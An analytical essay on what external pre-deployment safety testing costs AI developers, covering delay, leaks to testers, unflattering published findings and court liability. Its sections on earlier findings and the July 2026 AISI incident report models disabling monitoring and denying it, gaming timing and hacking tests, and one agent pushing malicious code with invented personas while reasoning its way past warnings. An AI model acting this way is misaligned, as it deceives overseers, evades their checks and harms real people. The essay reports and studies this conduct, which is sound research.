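If an important release raises revenue by 10%, which seems a reasonable guess, a month's delay costs about $410 million, less than 1% of a year's revenue. On the same assumption, the 13 days before GPT-5.6's launch cost OpenAI about $180 million. Both figures probably overstate the lost profit, because running a model for customers is expensive and new customers don't all arrive on the first day. They could be too low if customers tired of waiting sign up with a rival and stay there.

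The last column helps explain why companies fought over 90 days. Thirty days is about a quarter of a doubling, or a 21% advantage, which customers might not notice. METR's main estimate of GPT-5.6's task length was about 11 hours, but its margin of error ran from 5 hours to 40, so a 21% difference would fall well within that range. Ninety days is most of a doubling. A developer with a three-month lead could lose all of it if its rivals didn't have to wait too.

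A developer can still use a model internally while its public release is delayed. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 had significantly accelerated its own development work, and a rule that delays only public release doesn't remove that benefit. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a much stricter rule, under which a developer could use a new model only for safety testing during the first 10 days, perhaps rising to 90. If a company relies on its newest model to build the next one, that restriction could easily hurt it more than the sales lost to a delayed release.

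### Who loses most by waiting?

A fixed wait is a poor costly signal because it mostly doesn't hurt uncommitted developers more than committed ones. If two developers have the same sales and rivals, a 30-day wait costs both the same revenue, however much either cares about safety. The cost depends on how close the race is.

This explanation fits the positions companies reportedly took on the May draft about as well as differences in commitment to safety do. According to SiliconANGLE, which cites Politico, opponents included Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, while OpenAI supported the order. Meta was the only one of six big developers that wasn't already giving the government early access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, which cites the New York Times. But Axios describes both Meta and Musk's AI company as trying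 aggressively to catch up with the leaders, so both had commercial reasons to dislike waiting. And xAI was already giving the government access, so a company's leader can oppose a long official review while the company still agrees to be tested.

A developer loses less by waiting when its rivals must wait too. If every leading developer waits 30 days, they all lose some sales, but none falls behind the others. OpenAI had a little of this protection in June because the government had also restricted Anthropic, its closest rival. But when every developer waits, the wait is a pooling outcome, so observers can't use it to tell developers apart.

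A wait without a fixed end could distinguish committed developers from uncommitted ones better than a fixed wait. Suppose two companies each promise not to launch until they have fixed every serious problem that testers find. The committed company has worked on its safeguards all along and needs 5 days, while the uncommitted one has neglected them and needs 25. At about $14 million a day, the table's 10% case, the promise costs the first company $70 million and the second $350 million. However, a very capable model may need more repairs than a weak one even if its developer has been careful.

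Anthropic has come closest to making such a promise. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks to develop new protections (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That is longer than the government's 30 days, and at the rate of progress METR estimates, the length of tasks the best models can complete would grow by about 30% in those six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If the model was otherwise ready to sell, waiting is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. But Anthropic decides for itself when it is satisfied, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had launched too soon.

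## What could leak to competitors?

Outside testers see a model before a developer's rivals do, and some of what they learn could help those rivals. Unlike a delay, which costs the developer money every time, a leak may never happen. How much a developer should worry depends on what testers could give away and how likely they are to do it.

### What a tester can learn

Even a tester who can only send requests to a model learns that it exists, roughly when it will launch, and what it does well and badly. Some testers also see the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. Others learn how the safeguards work or how the company trained the model. The table gives rough guesses at what each of these is worth to a rival.

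| What the tester learns | How a rival could use it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| The model's existence and launch date | To time its own launch | Days or weeks |
| Strengths and failures | To choose which abilities to work on or advertise | Until launch, when anyone can test the model |
| Reasoning text | As examples for training its own model | Months, if customers never see the full text |
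| How the safeguards work | To build similar ones | Until the developer changes them |
| The model's size and design | As a hint about what to build | Months |
| Training methods, data and computing power | To build a better model of its own | Perhaps a year or more |

Most of the secrets that ordinary testing exposes become public when the model launches. A rival that hears about a model two weeks early could bring forward an announcement, but it couldn't build a better model in that time. Training methods stay sensitive for longer because a rival can use them on its next model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information.

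Details of the safeguards are more useful to criminals than to competitors. If a rival copied a good filter, the public would probably benefit.

Testers can sometimes work out things that the developer never told them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. A model calculates its scores for these words by multiplying an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed table. It may score 100,000 words, but the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. A tester who collects full sets of scores for more than *h* prompts can count those ways to find *h*, which is a good clue to the model's size.

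### How secrets could get out

Testers may later work for a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices, could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies could also pass on know-how without meaning to. A tester who has seen a training trick work at one company might ask another why it doesn't use it. But developers' own employees know far more than testers do, and they change jobs too, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

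Even a loyal tester can lose a developer's secrets if its security is weak. Testers hold passwords, notes and results, and they may hire contractors whom the developer has never met. Testers also tend to work for several developers. The security company Irregular has tested models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a thief who broke into its systems might learn about all four.

Governments can pass information on as well. The British and American institutes have tested a model together, though in September 2026 the US government asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. Under the June 2026 executive order, access can extend beyond federal agencies to "trusted partners" that the government selects, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. Some of those partners could be building their own models. In *New AI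 Executive Order*, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) also mention the risks of foreign espionage and public requests for government records. American law lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public, so espionage seems the more serious risk.

The last channel is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A dishonest tester could send an unreleased model a huge number of questions, save the answers, and give them to a rival to train on. But the rival can collect answers as a customer after launch, so the tester saves it only a few weeks. The exceptions are material the rival couldn't get as a customer, namely hidden reasoning text and answers from a version without safeguards. Developers can also limit how many questions testers send. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer said its testers could send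 requests faster than customers could, but only up to a cap.

### Leaks on record

The clearest case involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the general public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model in April 2026, on the same day Anthropic announced its limited release.

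One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg reported, in an extract published by Slashdot, that this person already had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. It knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with AI developers on training.

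The evidence for this is good. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond one vendor's systems. By 28 April it had cut the group off and reported no other problems with access, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which says there were three intruders. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, but there is much less evidence for that.

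So a restricted model did leak through someone who had been hired to evaluate models. It's less clear that this counts against independent testers such as METR. Bloomberg didn't name the company that did the evaluation work, which may have been routine paid work for Anthropic. There is also no sign that a competitor gained anything. The group said it had used Mythos for tasks like building simple websites, partly to avoid being noticed.

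Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that Anthropic itself had leaked the model's existence by leaving details in a publicly accessible database. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the article, thought that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak almost inevitable. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 people and about 86% with 2,000. A small team of testers is therefore much safer than a large programme for early customers. Lindner also said that China must already have got into Mythos if a random forum could, but that was a guess.

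The Irregular incidents of 2026 showed poor security at a tester, but no one has reported that any secrets leaked. In May, models that Irregular was testing got onto the internet by mistake and broke into real companies' systems. Some of the models in its tests were not yet public, according to CyberScoop. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, about two months later. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August the company wouldn't say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google confirmed in September that it had also been affected.

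There is no documented case of a competitor getting a developer's secrets through an outside tester. Charnock and colleagues consider such leaks unlikely, and the record so far is consistent with that, but it would look much the same if a few leaks had gone unnoticed. Developers didn't hear for two months that their models had attacked real companies, and a tester who takes an idea to a new job leaves far less evidence than such an attack.

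### What protection costs

The cheapest protection is a confidentiality agreement. It gives testers a good reason to keep quiet, but if one of them tells a competitor anyway, a court can't undo the disclosure.

Testing on the developer's own servers is more secure because the model's weights stay there. But the developer may be able to read the tester's questions, which the tester wants to keep private. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation, argues that both sides therefore need privacy. The developer that answered the Future of Life Institute said it kept no record of its testers' inputs or the model's replies. This protects the testers' questions but makes it harder for the developer to notice if a tester is copying the model.

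Testers who need internal documents require closer supervision. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries use, including temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, background checks, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. These protections take staff time, and the employees who know how to set them up may be busy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the testing team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also calls for a waiting period before people move between developers and testers. The waiting period would slow leaks but could discourage specialists from becoming testers.

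Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been discussing other rules, under which company employees might watch embedded evaluators at work and evaluators might have to work with only one developer at a time. Being watched could make it awkward for a tester to follow up a suspicion or talk frankly with an engineer. The second rule would leave each developer with fewer testers to choose from, in a field that already has few experienced ones.

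Software may eventually do some of this work. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer where a test can run without either side seeing the other's material. For now, everyone involved has to be online at the same time to use one. Charnock and colleagues also expect that privacy tools like these must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

Classified facilities offer the best protection against foreign spies, but only people with security clearance can work in them, and the public is unlikely to see much of what they find. The June executive order relies partly on classified testing. It also requires that early government access come with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against untrustworthy insiders. WilmerHale expected that developers would need to negotiate the details, including who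 would receive a model and what would happen to trade secrets and weights. Cooper and colleagues advised companies to get legal and technical assurances before handing anything over. The White House planned to show the detailed framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how good the protections are.

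### Does accepting the risk show commitment?

The risk of a leak is probably a small cost next to a long delay. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a tester leaks a training method that lets rivals catch up by three months. Suppose also that losing a month of its lead costs a developer as much as launching a month late, or about $410 million on the earlier estimate for OpenAI. The expected loss is then:

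1% × 3 × $410 million ≈ $12 million

That is slightly less than the cost of one day's delay. If the chance of a leak were 10%, the expected loss would equal the cost of about nine days' delay. These probabilities are invented, but a leak would have to be fairly likely for the expected loss to exceed the cost of a month's delay.

The loss also depends on the developer's technical lead. A company whose rivals already have equally good methods would lose almost nothing from the same leak. If observers treat openness to testers as a sign of commitment, they will overrate companies with few secrets and underrate the leader, which may care just as much about safety.

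A committed developer might even have more to fear from theft than an uncommitted one. If someone stole a version without safeguards, the committed developer would worry about the people it might harm as well as the lost sales, while the uncommitted one would worry mostly about the sales. But a costly signal requires the uncommitted developer to have more to lose.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic is one of the leading AI developers, so it has a lot to lose if that team leaks its secrets. But a less committed company with equally valuable secrets would take much the same commercial risk by giving this access, so the risk of leaks can't be what makes Anthropic's decision convincing evidence of commitment.

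A developer that doesn't want anyone to look closely can also use secrecy as an excuse, calling almost anything a trade secret. Outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise because the same facts often matter to both rivals and testers. Knowing the amount of computing power behind a model, for instance, could help a rival copy it and help a tester judge how capable it might be. A person who knew about developers' past dealings with testers told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

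When a developer refuses one form of access, the alternatives it offers are some evidence of its motive. A company that won't email its training records but lets two testers read them in a locked room is probably worried about leaks. That worry is a weaker excuse for turning down every arrangement, since, as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers.

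Anthropic gave Mythos to Google and Microsoft, which build competing models, so it could hardly claim that letting a few testers send prompts to Mythos would reveal too much to competitors.

Redactions are harder for outsiders to judge, but it helps if the tester can say that they exist. OpenAI told Reuters that its reviewers can disclose when it has made large cuts, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). One contract that Reuters saw goes further and lets reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent. A developer that signs such a contract can't easily use secrecy as an excuse, but one that refuses may still be honest, especially if it is small and could lose most of its business if a single method leaked.

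## What happens when testers publish unflattering findings?

Outside testers can embarrass a developer by publishing what its model did, even if they reveal no confidential information. The developer's risk depends partly on how the model behaves and partly on who decides which findings become public.

### Who controls publication

The four best-known testers publish in different ways, and outsiders know only some of the terms.

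| Tester | Where its findings appear | What the developer may review or cut | What mostly stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Its own website and developers' system cards | Not public | Test questions, detailed methods, advice to security officials |
| CAISI | Its website, lately for Chinese models | Not public | Nearly all results on unreleased American models |
| METR | Its own website and system cards | Varies by contract | Confidential material it has seen |
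| Apollo | System cards and its own papers | The developer writes the card | Anything that neither side writes up |

AISI, the British institute, publishes bad results about named models even though it relies on developers' goodwill for access. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model, tested before its release, overstepped its task more often than two of its predecessors. If developers can veto AISI's reports, they don't seem to do it often. CAISI, the American institute, says so little publicly that outsiders can't tell whether its agreements, its small budget or political caution is the reason.

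METR usually publishes without a developer's approval, but it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of its 2025 report on GPT-5 because METR had seen sensitive information. It said the other reports on its website hadn't required such approval. A tester who sees more of a company's secrets may have to give the company more say over the report.

A system card gives the developer still more control, though some developers have used it to publish harsh findings. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model. METR's work also appears in Anthropic's cards, including the one that *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews section by section. But readers of a card can't tell what the developer left out.

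### Earlier findings of deception and cheating

The first widely noticed case came in December 2024. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 for scheming by giving it a goal and letting it find made-up documents suggesting that its overseers would interfere with that goal. In one test, o1 tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time. When Apollo questioned it afterwards, it usually denied what it had done.

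OpenAI published these results in o1's system card the day it launched a $200-a-month subscription that included the model, so it evidently didn't expect the findings to ruin sales. Apollo's paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, also reported scheming by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, so OpenAI's customers couldn't easily avoid the problem by switching to a rival.

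In April 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in roughly 1–2% of its attempts at METR's tasks. In one task that called for faster code, the model interfered with the timing instead. METR's finding is harder to dismiss as artificial than Apollo's, because METR was only measuring how well o3 could do the work, while Apollo had designed its scenarios to elicit misbehavior.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent from 2026, an AISI study of cheating in hacking tests. AISI ran each of five models 475 times and counted any forbidden shortcut as an attempt to cheat. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. When asked later, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The cheating rates are much higher than METR's figure for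 o3, but the tasks and the definition of cheating were different, so the difference doesn't show that models became more dishonest.

A reader of that study in July might have concluded that Anthropic was the more careful company, but two weeks later AISI published findings that suggested the opposite.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI was comparing two practice networks it uses for hacking tests. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

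On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, stopped the tests within about an hour, and then reviewed every run. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, took two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

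Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). A gap this large probably isn't due to chance. But some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so misbehavior in one run could have made it more likely in others.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It hadn't told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake. AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

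The programmer Simon Willison (2026) went further. He was surprised that AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access, and said that this and the missing filters made the attacks "entirely unsurprising". This is a good criticism of AISI's security, but it's less convincing as an excuse for Mythos 5, because agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs, and AISI says Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

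### Why did newer models behave better?

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first statement, which called for a "broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. Anthropic was blunter in its later account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

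AISI published its second report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the same day. One question was whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise, as its written reasoning often suggested. The researchers took the progress summary the model was using just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

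When given more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run Järviniemi and colleagues observed. Even when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments always favoured continuing the task, whereas a simple misunderstanding would have produced errors in both directions.

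They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
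| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they compared and that newer Claude models did much better, but they disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped. AISI says it can't confidently credit training, because the newer models are also much better at noticing when their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would score very well but might still be dangerous in use.

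Some evidence supports Anthropic's position. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during another partner's tests. It found that adding more training exercises about good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. But biased reasoning is only one cause of the attacks, and the experiment doesn't rule out that awareness of tests also contributed.

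Both explanations could easily be true. It would help to know how often the newer models misbehave when they don't suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this effect. Yet by Anthropic's own measure, awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5.

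Anthropic doesn't seem to have picked its numbers to flatter its new models, since it published worse figures for them than AISI did. In Anthropic's September simulation of a similar attack, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5. In AISI's simulations, the two newer models scored 1% or less. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

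Anthropic's earlier account of its own incidents was too favorable. In July it said that they were closer to operational failures, and that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim after finding that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. AISI can't fully check the training explanation because it lacks information about how Anthropic trained the models, so even outside testers who can publish what a model did may still depend on the developer to find out why.

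Anthropic and AISI each controlled something the other needed. They agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, so a third organisation will be able to check both accounts.

### What the episode cost each developer

Press coverage didn't divide the blame in proportion to what each model had done. Moon (2026) put OpenAI first in the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, although OpenAI's model had taken only two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. Dunton (2026) named both companies under the headline *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. A reader who saw only the headlines would have thought the two developers had done about equally badly.

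This changed in October, when the new reports focused on Mythos 5. Anthropic's detailed reply gave journalists more to write about, including the quotation about dishonesty. Its candour probably brought a second round of bad publicity, which a company that kept quiet might have avoided.

Neither company seems to have lost many customers over the incident. There is no public evidence that any left because of it, though businesses rarely explain publicly why they cancel a contract. Mythos 5 had relatively few customers because Anthropic offered it only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A related model, Fable 5, was widely available but came with filters against hacking, and AISI stressed that its test conditions didn't match commercial use.

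The episode also took a lot of staff time. AISI had to search around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports. For its own incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. A company that didn't want to find such behaviour could have skipped most of that work.

Testers lost some access as well. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external hacking tests, and Anthropic now requires security measures from partners who run unreleased models without filters. These precautions are sensible after agents have attacked real people, but they also give developers another respectable reason, besides secrecy, to turn testers away.

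### Is alarm good advertising?

Some alarming findings also show that a model is powerful. A security firm that reads that a model can break into a company's network may want to buy the model. If developers gain from frightening headlines, they give up little by submitting to tests that might produce them.

This objection is strongest for findings about ability. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people called its claims marketing hype, but AISI's tests suggested the claims had real substance. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a later version completed one of AISI's practice networks in 6 of 10 attempts, and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Praise from a government institute is more believable than a company's own announcement, so it may be better advertising.

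OpenAI got a similar endorsement in December 2026. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models beat the most difficult practice network the AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. Testers can make such results less useful as advertising by saying what they don't prove. AISI did this for Mythos Preview, explaining that its networks had no active defenders and that it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected system. But headlines usually leave such warnings out.

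Findings about conduct are much less useful to a sales department. A business that pays for faster code doesn't want a model that tampers with the timer, let alone one that deceives strangers on its behalf. The AISI incident included some evidence of ability, since the worst run lasted more than 34 hours and involved extensive planning. But the attack failed, and a member of the public spotted the malicious code.

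Developers' behaviour also suggests that they don't welcome all alarming publicity. Reuters reported that AI companies had sought control over what outside evaluators publish, which would make little sense if every frightening report brought in customers. They may want evaluators to publish only flattering findings. A developer with that power could turn outside testing into advertising by letting evaluators report that its model was powerful but stopping them from reporting that the model had lied.

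### Do bad findings hurt careless developers more?

Testing works as a costly signal only if it harms careless developers more than careful ones. Bad publicity could have that effect, but only if enough of the bad findings become public.

Suppose again that a reputation for commitment is worth 100 to any developer, and that testing costs 20 in staff time and delay. Testers find a serious problem in a careless developer's model 60% of the time and in a careful one's 20% of the time. Each serious problem that becomes public does 200 worth of damage. If *q* is the share of serious findings that testers publish, the expected costs are:

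careless developer: 20 + 60% × 200 × *q* = 20 + 120*q*

careful developer: 20 + 20% × 200 × *q* = 20 + 40*q*

If testers publish everything they find, testing costs the careless developer 140 and the careful one 60. The careless developer refuses and the careful one accepts, so observers can tell them apart. If testers publish only half of what they find, the costs fall to 80 and 40, and both accept. The careless developer's cost is 20 + 120*q*, where *q* is the share of serious findings that testers publish. It refuses only when this cost is more than the 100 it gains by accepting, so testers must publish more than two-thirds of their serious findings.

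Choosing a less thorough tester has the same effect as suppressing findings. A tester who notices half as many problems halves the expected damage to the developer, even if it publishes everything it finds. The signal also fails if alarming findings attract enough customers. If each one brings in 70 worth of new business, the net damage falls from 200 to 130, and the careless developer would accept testing because it would cost only 98, even with full publication.

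The 60% and 20% figures are invented, and the real gap between careful and careless developers may be smaller. In AISI's simulations, Anthropic made both the worst of the eight models and one of the two that never tried to deliver malicious code. If one company's models can differ that much, a single bad result is weak evidence about how careful the company is.

A good result can also mislead. GPT-5.5 scored 0%, but the reasons it wrote for holding back were mostly practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such models might misbehave more often if attacking were easier. A careless developer with a weaker model could therefore look better on this test than a careful one with a stronger model.

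Generous access can also make a developer look worse. AISI could compare the models' actions with their written reasoning only because it had the full reasoning text, and it ran every model with the filters against hacking switched off. All eight models in its second report came from Anthropic or OpenAI, as did all five in the July cheating study. A developer that never gives AISI this kind of access can't appear in results like these. If the public judges companies by the number of bad headlines, it will penalise the ones that let testers look closely.

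Observers can partly correct for this by treating a refusal as bad news, but they need to know why the developer refused. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) says that Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time in September, reportedly because of a White House request. This was five weeks after the incident report, so it could easily have looked as if Anthropic was avoiding its harshest critic. But AISI's October report includes Mythos 5.1, with its filters off and its reasoning visible, so if Anthropic wanted to keep AISI from publishing anything about that model, it failed within seven weeks.

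## Can test findings be used against the developer in court?

A bad test result can hurt a developer years after press coverage of it has ended. If a model injures somebody, that person's lawyers will want to show what the developer knew before launch, and an outside tester's report may give them dated, written evidence of it.

No court seems to have relied on an outside tester's report yet in a case against a leading AI developer. Anyone judging the risk therefore has to work from older cases about other products, mostly under American law, because most of the lawsuits are in the United States.

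### What a written warning proves

People hurt by a product in the United States usually bring several claims at once, and a tester's warning matters differently in each.

- **Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the company knew of the danger or should have known, and a written warning proves that it knew.
- **Defective design** doesn't depend on carelessness. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. That is difficult if a tester had pointed out a cheap fix.
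- **Failure to warn** means not telling users about a danger that the company knew of or that experts could have discovered at the time. A tester's report can prove either.
- **Punitive damages** punish a company on top of compensating its victim. In California they require clear and convincing evidence of something like a conscious disregard for people's safety. A company can hardly disregard a danger it has never heard of, so a warning probably matters most here.

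*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that it is still unclear whether a chatbot counts as a product under product liability law. But in a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a judge let claims of negligence and strict liability (which doesn't require proof of carelessness) go ahead in part, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

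### The Ford Pinto

The classic example of test results hurting a company in court is the Ford Pinto. In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned but survived.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, the appeal judge Tamura (1981) set out what Ford had known from crashing Pintos before the car went on sale. The tests were partly to see whether the design would meet a proposed federal standard for impacts at 20 miles per hour. The design failed, with the fuel tank bursting and leaking at 21 miles per hour. A Pinto with a stronger rear frame passed, as did tanks with a rubber lining. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a crash like the one in the case,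 at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that top managers knew all this and went ahead to save money. Other evidence supported him. Copp's successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. Managers at an April 1971 meeting had also discussed a report on how much Ford would save by putting off even minimal fixes.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that amount. People still quote the larger figure, and Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010) corrects a newspaper that did so.

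The tests that hurt Ford's case were its own, so keeping outside testers away wouldn't have protected it. Ford was at fault for how it responded to the tests, not for running them. According to Tamura's opinion, engineers in the industry were expected to redesign and retest a prototype that failed, and Ford sold the car without doing so.

### The same flaw, fixed and ignored

Suppose an outside tester tells a developer, two weeks before launch, that a certain kind of prompt makes its model write working ransomware. Months later a criminal uses the model to lock a hospital's computers for ransom, and a patient whose treatment is delayed suffers lasting harm. The patient sues the developer.

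| | The developer fixed the flaw | The developer ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | It blocks the prompt and has the tester try again | It files the report and launches on time |
| The attack | The criminal finds a different trick | The criminal uses the trick in the report |
| Negligence | The report is evidence of reasonable care | The report proves that the developer knew |
| Defective design | The remaining danger may have been hard to remove | The developer left out a fix that it could have made |
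| Failure to warn | Weak, if the developer disclosed the remaining risk | Strong, if it kept quiet |
| Punitive damages | Very unlikely | Possible, especially if senior managers read the report |

In both cases the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm, but that argument is much weaker if a tester had predicted this crime.

Outside testing doesn't guarantee that a court will find the developer careful, even if all its rivals do the same tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be more than what is common. The precedent is a 1932 case in which a court held that tugboats that lost their barges in a storm should have carried radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs did. A court could also treat NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. That guidance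 calls for a plan to stop developing or deploying a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and *Catastrophic Liability* suggests that many companies have no such plan.

Real cases will often fall between the two columns. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 after fixing many of the jailbreaks that AISI had found, while AISI was still finding more. If someone used a remaining jailbreak to cause harm, OpenAI's records would show both that it had worked hard on the problem and that it knew the problem wasn't solved. A court would have to decide whether launching at that point was reasonable.

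### How a report reaches the court

Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents (called discovery) from the other and from outsiders, including testers. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and a tester doesn't prevent this, though a judge can order the lawyers to keep what they see secret.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, but it doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a developer can't hide a test result by emailing it to a lawyer. A separate rule protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. An ordinary pre-launch test fits neither rule well, because its main purpose is to find out whether the model is safe.

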